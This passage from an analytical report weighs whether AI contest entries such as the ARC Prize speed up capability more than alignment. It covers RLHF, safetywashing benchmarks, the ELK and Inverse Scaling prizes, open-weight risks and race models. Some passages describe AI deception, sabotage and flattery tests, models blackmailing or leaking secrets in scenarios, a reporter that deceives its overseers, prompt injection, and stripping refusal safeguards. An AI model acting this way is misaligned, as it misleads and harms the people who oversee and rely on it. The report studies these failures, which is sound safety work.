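Neither Christiano nor the critic estimated a, the progress in alignment, in the same units. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people worked on alignment at the time and five of them spent three years on RLHF. If they were as productive as the rest of the field, they advanced alignment by 15/100 of a year, or about eight weeks. RLHF would pass the test easily on Christiano's figure of a few days but only break even at the top of the critic's range.

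Those years may not have been as productive as average. Christiano concedes that most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working only later. He had misjudged the scale needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have done something else in the meantime, so the early start gained them less than he had hoped. RLHF also rewards answers that look good to people, which can hide a problem without fixing it. Christiano responds that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study what it conceals, and that companies without RLHF would cover up such problems by cruder means.

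Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capability. Christiano answered that doing something sooner is most of what any scientist achieves, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The test supports him, because if others would have invented RLHF a year later, the alignment benefit of his work and its speed-up of capability both last about a year, so a and c shrink together and their ratio stays roughly the same.

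### Whether competition improves alignment

Christiano was defending one technique, but Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the race itself has been good for alignment, because companies that want to release new models need better tools for checking them. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A separate model scores the results. Misalignment scores fell during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though Rinehart names xAI as an exception. Drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, he adds that people often learn what makes them safer only by trying things, and that they lose this knowledge if they stop.

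Trial and error works well as long as people survive the errors, but they wouldn't survive the catastrophes at issue here. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend may not hold for much more capable models. Competition also may not have caused the fall in scores, since the same companies employed alignment researchers who wanted better tools anyway.

Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models to test whether safety scores measure safety at all. They combined each model's results on a dozen ordinary tests, such as school mathematics and common sense, into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

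| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
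| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the top four benchmarks in the table track capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. A company could train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and announce progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

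Small choices in scoring can determine whether a benchmark mainly measures alignment or capability. Two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right had correlations with accuracy of 20.1% and 95.5% on the same questions.

Because the method compares different models, it can't show whether a new technique makes a given model safer without making it more capable. An inventor can test that more directly by applying the technique to one model and measuring its safety and capability before and after. A low correlation between a safety benchmark and capability also doesn't mean the benchmark is good.

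Later research supports the general warning but complicates it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model has to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on R-Judge's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five can tell safe from unsafe to some degree. Three of the benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models quite differently. With seven models, Wang and colleagues had found an apparently strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 (+0.02).

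In the same research, models that knew more completed more customer-service tasks but were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes similar early signs from several other groups but does not independently verify them. One reason for the pattern may be that, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out, the ability to teach chemistry is also an ability to help someone do harm.

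These findings partly support Rinehart. If bad behaviour tends to grow with capability, then misalignment scores that fall while capability rises probably reflect real alignment work, not just better models. But developers now train towards those scores. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment at Anthropic, as welcoming a metric "to hill-climb on", and a company that optimises for a metric may improve the score more than the behaviour.

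The benefit Rinehart describes also depends on customers who dislike being deceived, and the ARC Prize has no equivalent. Its leaderboards reward correct answers and efficient play, so an entrant who makes her system safer gains nothing there unless the change also raises its score.

### An entry built to be readable

Case and Danger entered the ARC-AGI-2 contest with AlexNot, a system they defend partly on safety grounds. It contains no neural network. It looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid with as few errors as possible, on the principle that the best explanation compresses the examples most. It searches by evolution, varying promising programs and keeping the better ones, and hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. A person can read every step of its reasoning. AlexNot also produces a range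 of possible answers, each with a probability, rather than a single guess.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. Case and Danger compare this with the top three results of 2025, although those teams faced private puzzles. Each puzzle took AlexNot about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, which they calculate is more than 5,000 times cheaper. On the contest's hardware, it processed all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes. That left most of the nine hours for the neural system they combined it with to reach their higher leaderboard score.

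They argue that AI of this kind would be easier to check and secure, and that cheap systems on ordinary hardware would keep power from concentrating. They want the field to keep neural networks and propose hybrids, including ways for language models to convert parts of themselves into readable programs that would suit companies' commercial interests.

The chance that anyone adopts AlexNot's ideas multiplies both a and c, so it drops out of the ratio. The ratio depends on what adopters would do with the ideas. If companies moved much of their models' reasoning into programs that people can read, alignment researchers would gain a great deal, probably enough to far outweigh the few hours by which a successful contest method might bring AI forward. But a rival team can also take the efficient search, attach it to a neural network and ignore the rest. The high score came from the combined entry,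 in which people can read AlexNot's programs but can't read the neural network's reasoning in the same way. Case and Danger have put the code in the public domain, so they can't choose which half of the idea other people use.

AlexNot is still a better candidate than most entries because its readability is part of how it works. If a safety feature is optional, others will probably drop it as soon as it lowers their scores.

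The paper track's judges look at more than the score, but the top three papers in both 2024 and 2025 were all about solving puzzles. In 2024, ARC Prize gave its awards to work on combining two ways of solving them, on test-time training, and on searching for programs. The 2025 winners covered tiny networks, language models that improve their own programs, and solving puzzles without prior training. With 708 papers in 2026, a paper whose main contribution was to alignment would have had to compete for the attention of judges and readers who mostly want to know what raises scores.

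AlexNot's subject is more fashionable. The ARC Prize research summit in October 2026 was devoted to combining neural networks with symbolic methods. But that audience would be interested in AlexNot mainly as a route to more capable systems. An alignment idea probably gets the most attention from this contest when it also has a large c, whereas the test favours a small c. The exception is an idea that AI developers need to hear about and would never read in an alignment journal.

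### Contests about alignment itself

Some contests have made alignment the task. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a research group unrelated to ARC Prize, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In one example, an AI system predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show. The system may predict that a thief will hack the camera so that the picture looks fine after the diamond is gone. Developers can train a "reporter" to read the system's internal state and answer questions, with the aim of having it report what the system knows. But a reporter that instead gives the answers a person watching the video would believe does just as well in training, because people can only grade answers they can check.

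Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a contest whose organisers had published a list of situations in which earlier ideas failed. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if the organisers had to think of a new situation to defeat it. They promised $50,000 for an idea that was new to them and either looked promising enough or took a new insight to break. They also answered questions and tried to comment on rough outlines, since a major aim was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

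One prizewinner, Sam Marks, suggested a test of smoothness. Suppose a thief raises a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The events in the room barely change between attempts, but a person watching the video suddenly stops noticing the theft. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the system's internal state changes only slightly. The organisers' counterexample was a system that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence changes it only slightly but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

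Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals, 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem or won the top prize. Several proposals contained something new to the organisers, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The Center later published a paper on a different open question that had become central to its approach. The contest did better at bringing people into the field. One entrant commented under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that they had spent much of their time on ideas that led nowhere but had learned some basics of modern machine learning.

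A typical proposal advanced alignment very little, but c was close to zero, so even a small contribution passed the test. An entrant could also get a specialist to explain why her idea failed, which is more useful to a beginner than a place in the middle of a leaderboard.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers hoped to find cases where training encourages behaviour that people don't want. In one winning task, the model has to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", but larger models are more likely to write "fonder". In another, text that the model is supposed to copy contains a new instruction, and larger models are more likely to follow it. Two of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' audit test today's agents for this weakness, known as prompt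 injection.

The Inverse Scaling Prize drew more than 80 entries. According to its results, eleven won third prizes, and none revealed a robust, important long-term problem that would have earned the grand prize. The organisers published the winning tasks. *Inverse Scaling*, their paper, identifies several reasons larger models do worse on such tasks, such as an easy question hidden inside a harder one.

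Some of the trends soon reversed. Google found that on two of the four tasks from the first round, performance got worse as models grew, then improved again in still larger ones. OpenAI reported the same reversal for GPT-4 on one of those tasks, as a reader noted in the comments on the second-round results. Companies would have fixed these failures just by building bigger models, so finding them early did little for alignment. The tasks also showed developers where their models reasoned badly, which helps improve capability. An entrant who wants a high ratio of a to c should look for a problem that is likely to remain, or get worse, as models improve.

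## What follows from having to publish the solution

The ARC Prize gives official scores only to teams that have already published their solutions, so an entrant who builds a good solver has little choice about whether to share how it works. Outside a contest, she could keep the method to herself, show it to a few people or publish it years later. This report has so far covered publication only as the route by which a method reaches the companies, but it also affects who can use AI, who can misuse it and whether she can change her mind.

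### Ideas, code and weights

She can publish an idea, the code that carries it out, or trained weights, the numbers inside a model after training. An idea may fit in one sentence, such as "retrain the model briefly on each puzzle's examples". Code saves other people the months it takes to make the idea work. Weights save them the cost of training, which for leading general models runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Training the tiny networks that have won ARC Prize paper awards costs far less, so anyone with the code can reproduce the weights.

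The report sets out a scale of access to a model. At one end, nobody outside the company can use it. At the next levels, people can use it through an app, then use it from their own software, and then adjust it on the company's computers. People call all of these models closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a few developers also release the training data and code.

A company with a closed model can add a filter or shut an abuser's account after release. If the weights are public, hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep it and pass it on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one.

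An idea is even harder to withdraw, because there is no file to delete. Keeping the code private doesn't keep the idea private for long either, as MindsAI found when its rivals worked out its method.

### The value of being able to wait

Option value is what a person gains from being able to decide later, when she knows more. It is largest when one of her choices is irreversible.

Suppose a method has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being dangerous. In arbitrary units, publishing a harmless method is worth 10, and publishing a dangerous one costs 60. Never publishing is worth 0. If she has to decide now, she should publish, because the expected value is

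0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

Now suppose she can wait a year, and by then will know whether the method is dangerous. The delay makes a harmless method less useful, so publishing it is worth only 8. She will publish if it is harmless and keep quiet if it isn't, which is worth

0.9 × 8 = 7.2

The option value is the difference, 4.2, and it exists because she can't take back a dangerous method after publishing it. If she could withdraw it before it did any harm, publishing now would be worth 9, and she would only lose by waiting.

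She may not learn everything in a year. If her chance of spotting a real danger is d, waiting is worth 1.2 + 6d, which beats publishing now only when d is above 30%. So being able to wait is worth little to someone who doesn't expect to learn much.

In 2024, ARC Prize teams could see their final scores before deciding whether to publish their solutions. In 2025, Chollet and colleagues required teams to share their solutions before seeing those scores. An entrant loses little under the new rule, because she would learn almost nothing about danger from the final score. It is a second measurement of how well her system solves puzzles, and she has already seen the first on the public leaderboard. At most, a startlingly high score might make her reconsider.

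The closing date matters more, because finding out whether a method is dangerous could take longer than the contest allows. She would have to try it on large general models or ask specialists how somebody might misuse it. She can still withdraw before she publishes, but she would lose her chance of a prize. On the 2025 terms, with $25,000 for the best score, a serious contender with a 9% chance of winning would give up about $2,300 in expected winnings. That is a small loss if she fears the method, though it will feel larger after six months of work.

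A contest entrant who has to publish the solution can't release it in stages, as a company can. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 first to selected security partners for testing, then to more people through the company's service, and finally by publishing the weights.

But staging doesn't catch everything. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. By the time of the test, Z.AI could no longer restrict who had the model.

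### The case for openness

When a few companies own all the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purpose. With an open model, a hospital can run AI on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere, and speakers of a small language can adapt the model without waiting for a company to do it. A government or rival firm can also use an open model if a company cuts off access to its own. Tse and colleagues make this case at length. Some of them work for Z.AI, which publishes open models and so has an interest in the conclusion, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts the spread of power and safety research among the benefits.

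Outsiders can also check an open model properly, because they have the weights. They can study its internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. They can reach a closed model only through the company's service, and they can't see inside it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was useful, but Anthropic could have vetoed it.

Openness can also narrow the leaders' advantage, because competitors don't have to start from nothing. The measured size of that advantage depends on the test. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability and measures how long ago closed models matched today's best open ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar comparison for hacking skills.

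| Measured by | Period or date | Ability | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is probably longer than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train models to do well on public tests, so the private figure is a better guide to how models handle new work.

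A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model four months behind can manage tasks less than half as long as the leader's. The leader can manage tasks more than five times as long as a model nine months behind can. Open models therefore weaken the leading companies' hold on AI but do not end it.

### Open models and biological weapons

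The case against also rests on this lag. Within a year, an open model will probably be able to do whatever a closed model can do now, helpful or harmful, and its developer will have less control over who uses it.

The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate filters on its inputs and outputs, and watches for suspicious accounts. If the weights are published, only the refusal training goes with them, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Most people wouldn't know how to do this, but as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can strip the safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Customers who adapt a model for innocent purposes also sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident.

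*CyberDualEval* (2026) suggests that open models can refuse far less often than closed ones, even before anyone tampers with them. It gave ten models hundreds of requests to demonstrate or exploit software flaws. Five of the seven closed models refused them all. Of the three open models, one refused ten times, one refused five times and GLM-5.3 never refused. The strict models also refused the lower-risk requests that a defender might make, so they weren't simply better.

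A closed model's outer filters can block harmful requests while its developer repairs the model itself. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, found that an early version of OpenAI's model with its outer filters turned off rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. With the full safeguards on, the model had refused these requests throughout. An open model has no outer filters once somebody runs it at home, and its developer can't make anyone install a repaired version.

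Developers of closed models can also act after release. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). If those scientists had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

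How much AI helps a would-be attacker is less clear. UK AISI found that by late 2025 models were better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at solving laboratory problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a company study in which models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did with harmless tasks that stand in for steps towards a weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models. Even with good advice, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The evidence makes it reasonable to worry about a capable open model, but it doesn't establish how likely an attack is.

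Developers often answer the worry by comparing a new model with what people can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open model with other open models and rates its effect on biological-weapons risk as limited. The comparison is sensible, since a model that adds nothing new adds no danger, but small increases accumulate. If each of 20 releases raises the risk by 2% over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own effect small, yet the risk ends up almost 50% higher than at the start.

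Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may help somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this with preventing harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defences that developers add afterwards. But an attacker who has the missing information can still give it to the model. Better defences outside AI, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would help against both open and closed models, and the lag gives governments some months to build them.

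Tse and colleagues don't list loss of control among the dangers that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that it does. If they are right, the misalignment terms in the forum competitor's formula cancel, and only concentrated power and weapons remain. There are decent arguments on each side and no good estimate of either quantity, so careful people can disagree about whether the result is positive or negative.

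### What a puzzle-solving method adds

Nearly all this evidence concerns large general models. A network with 7 million parameters, trained only on coloured grids, can't explain a laboratory procedure, however good it is at puzzles. It also does little to spread power. The best system of 2025 made puzzle-solving affordable for almost anyone, at about $0.20 per puzzle, but it didn't make other tasks cheaper.

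Other entries run on large open models. Most of these entries' usefulness and danger comes from the underlying model, which the public already has. The entrant adds a method, so she needs to know whether that method would make general models better at harmful work.

How useful a published method would be outside the contest depends on how it gets its feedback. A refinement loop needs a quick and reliable check on each attempt, such as the worked examples that come with puzzles or the tests that come with software. A loop from the contest could therefore help people find flaws in software, whether to fix or exploit them, but checking an idea in biology can take days or weeks in a laboratory. Test-time training faces a similar obstacle because it needs examples with known answers. I expect both to help much more with code than with weapons. Methods for the games are harder to judge, because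 a system that explores an unfamiliar environment and chooses its own goals might be useful in almost any field.

The size of the effect is easier to bound. In the most hopeful case from the earlier estimate, a method is worth 15 days of progress and has a one-in-eleven chance of catching on. If developers of open models were the only ones to use it, it would shorten the lag of about 120 days by an expected 1.4 days. People would get access to each new ability that much sooner, and governments would have that much less time to prepare for its misuse.

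Even that is generous, because closed companies can read the code too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that they frequently adopt techniques from open models. If a method helps both groups equally, publication moves everyone forward and the lag stays the same. A method that is useful only on cheap hardware does more to shorten the lag than one that improves with a larger budget. An entrant who values openness because it spreads power should consider which kind of method she has.

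For most entries, the effects of openness are small in both directions, and the speed-up matters at least as much. An entrant should think harder about publication if her method works on general models, needs little skill to use and helps with tasks unrelated to puzzles.

### The unilateralist's curse

Such an entrant may not be the only person who knows the method. Suppose 20 people have it, publishing it would do harm, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication would do good. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one publishes, even though each person is right 95% of the time.

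Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem. If N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, and their errors are independent, the chance that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

To bring the 64% down to 5%, each of the 20 would have to make the mistake only 0.26% of the time.

Nobody in the example is selfish or biased. The person with the highest estimate acts, and the highest estimate gets worse as more people join, even though the group's average estimate usually gets better. Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate as the true value plus a random error. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit. With four people, the chance of release is then about 50%.

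One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and they suggest several ways to do it.

- They can share what they know and try to agree. This is the obvious remedy, but sometimes sharing the information is the very thing in dispute. A contestant can't consult 8,000 rivals about a dangerous method without publishing it.

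- Each can correct her own estimate. She imagines that her decision settles the matter, which happens only if everyone else has held back, and treats their restraint as evidence that she is too optimistic. In one version of the model, a person who would otherwise act on any positive estimate should wait for one of at least 0.54 standard deviations if two people could act, and 1 if four could.

- They can let somebody else decide. Each keeps her own opinion but follows a law, a vote or a chosen person, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". If no vote is possible, she can act only if she thinks a majority would agree. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the next year could agree on safety guidelines.

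The main objection to deference is that it would also have stopped people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial.

The arithmetic can support the objection, because a vote protects a group against mistakes made by a few members but not against a mistake made by most of them. Suppose publication would do good, but each of 20 people has only a 30% chance of recognising this. If they decide separately, at least one will almost certainly publish. If they vote, the chance of a majority in favour is under 2%.

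Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the brave acts that succeeded and forget those that failed. They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public, and that earlier generations may have been so deferential that some recklessness helped them. They suspect that scientists now need less encouragement to act independently, because modern science rewards originality. These replies don't show that unilateral action was harmful on balance, and Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that it was.

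Publication can't be undone, which somewhat favors caution. A group that wrongly holds a method back can usually publish it the next year. But delay also does harm, and Ellsberg would have said that the war was part of that harm.

### Contestants with similar methods

Contestants often come up with similar methods, as they did with test-time training. But unlike the 20 people in the example, they have a reason to publish besides the common good, because the contest pays them to do it.

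Deferring to the existing institution, one of the proposed remedies, also does not work as intended here. A contestant who defers follows the organiser's rule and publishes her method. But the organiser adopted that rule before seeing the method, so nobody has judged whether publishing that method is wise.

One team would also achieve little by withholding its method. Suppose three rivals have the same method, and each has a 90% chance of publishing it. The team's silence keeps the method secret only if all three rivals stay silent too, which has a one in a thousand chance if they decide independently. But teams copy the same templates and read the same papers, so their decisions may not be independent. If one team decides that a method is too dangerous, the others are more likely to agree, which makes its restraint more likely to matter. Shared reading can also give all the teams the same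 blind spot, which a vote among them wouldn't reveal.

In the rare case where her decision does settle the matter, she should ask why the others are silent. They may have seen a danger that she missed, which would be a reason to hold back. But they may also want to sell the method, as a company would, or may never have thought of it, and neither is a reason for her to hold back.

The organiser could do more than any contestant. Bostrom and colleagues mention a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse and to ask outside experts about the doubtful ones. ARC Prize could similarly let a worried team submit its code privately, consult a few specialists, and award the prize while delaying publication. The decision to publish would then no longer fall to whichever team was most optimistic. An entrant can ask for such an arrangement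 by email before she enters.

If her idea is unlike everyone else's, she may have no rivals, and so face no curse. Staying silent would then stop the idea from becoming public, at least until somebody else had it, and she would keep the full option value of waiting. She is also the kind of entrant most likely to make a difference by publishing, so she has the most reason to decide before she starts what result would make her withdraw.

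## How taking part changes what the other participants do

The estimates so far assume that nobody else changes their behaviour. An estimate that a serious contest entry brings advanced AI forward by half an hour, for example, leaves out any further speed-up from companies that work faster because they saw the result. Economists study such responses with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own.

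### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of a race to advanced AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe. A team values its own safe win at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1 a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a catastrophe.

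Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.3, and that e is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, it scores 0.8, and the runner-up can beat that by setting its own just below 0.5. The runner-up would then have nearly a 50% chance of a safe win, while losing is worth nothing to it. So the leader has to cut its precautions too. It can stop at 0.3, because the runner-up could then match its score only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a catastrophe. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of catastrophe.

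When e is 0.5, the runner-up has less to gain from winning, so the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by e, capped at 1.

The table averages over all the capabilities that the teams might have, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
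| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column of the table. When capabilities are public, a larger field tends to leave the leader with a smaller lead. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut harms the team only if it wins, which happens less often in a larger field.

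Knowing more about capabilities generally raises the risk, because a team that knows it is nearly level with a rival has a reason to gamble. But when enmity is low and skipping precautions gains a team a lot (e and μ both 0.5), two teams face a 67% risk if capabilities are public and 78% if each knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, if neither team knows even its own capability. Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking (μ = 5, e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams skip precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

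The ARC Prize's public scores give companies some of this knowledge by showing how close their rivals are on the puzzles and games. But the teams in the model know one another's overall capability exactly, while a leaderboard measures one kind of skill. Companies would also learn much the same from other benchmarks if this one closed. An entrant adds her own system's score to the leaderboard, and OpenAI can learn very little about Google from it.

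Knowing more about a rival's progress may help firms keep an informal truce. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Catastrophe becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If the firms can hide their progress for a while, one that breaks the truce can build a larger lead before the other responds, so the truce is harder to sustain.

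In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to undercut it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use that knowledge to respond when a rival cheats. Real companies keep adjusting their plans, which is closer to the second model, but nobody has tested whether a leaderboard makes them more or less careful.

Fudenberg and Koh also show when two purely selfish firms would want to slow down. If profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and safety advances at half their top speed, then keeping pace with safety ("pacing") lowers that growth by 10 percentage points a year. If racing carries a constant hazard, pacing is better for both firms only when that hazard is above 10% a year. The firms race when the risk is low and pace when it is high, and in between either can be an equilibrium. They care only about lost profits, so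 they tolerate far more danger than the public would.

### Three companies and a commercial prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three companies. The race starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses only how much of its computing power to devote to capability research.

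At full speed, a company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers, and it finishes in 18 months. Its computing power doubles every six months whether or not it slows down, so a slower company has more of it at each later stage. Quadrupling computing power also only doubles the pace of research. For both reasons, halving the share used for capability research delays the finish by only about four months, to 22.1 months.

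Danger comes from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers. A year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Slower development allows more learning before each increase in capability, but it also adds months of exposure to the hazard. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

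The first company to finish has the best chance of commercial leadership, but not a certain one. A year's lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by about 2.5. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals therefore has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level.

A catastrophe at any company destroys all three. A company that speeds up counts the danger to its own future profits but not the equal danger to each rival's, so it ignores two thirds of the expected loss to the industry. (The model leaves out everyone else's losses.)

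Gan defines the value of a month as the cut in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. A company in the race accepts the delay only if that value is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is their monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half). The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. If a rule slowed all three companies equally, their odds of winning would stay the same and the whole industry's loss would count, so the bar would be r alone, or 0.25%.

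| | Share of computing power on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 | 81% |

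In the second row, removing the prize's link to speed cuts the risk from 75% to 12%. If each company instead kept competing for the prize but counted all the hazard it created, the risk would fall to 33%. The prize and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so the share that each explains depends on which is removed first. The second row alone therefore overstates the prize's share. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

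Gan chose κ so that the companies would spend 50% on research. The model therefore shows how strong a commercial prize would have to be to make companies race this hard, and what would follow if they did. It is not evidence that a commercial prize has this effect on real companies.

If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. Milder restraint by one company does no better, since cutting its research to 10% lowers the risk to 68%, while limiting all three to 10% lowers it to 52%. With a smaller prize, a slight slowdown by one company can lead its rivals to speed up.

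Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed in September 2026 to internal safety controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race, but it could make the race safer. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall to 53.6%, even though the companies would partly offset the gain by raising their research share to 75%.

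Full openness slows the companies down. If each published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all three equally. Each would then weigh the whole hazard against the time saved, as it would under a common rule, and the pace would drop to the one in the 69-month row. Any delay in publishing, or any research kept private, brings back part of the incentive to race. This result doesn't account for foreign rivals or the misuse of open models.

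The ARC Prize's publication rule binds the contestants but not the AI companies, which can still keep their own discoveries private. A published method reaches all the companies at about the same time. If it helps them equally, they all finish sooner, but each company's chance of finishing first stays the same, and so does its incentive to race.

### A month of hazard and a month of deaths

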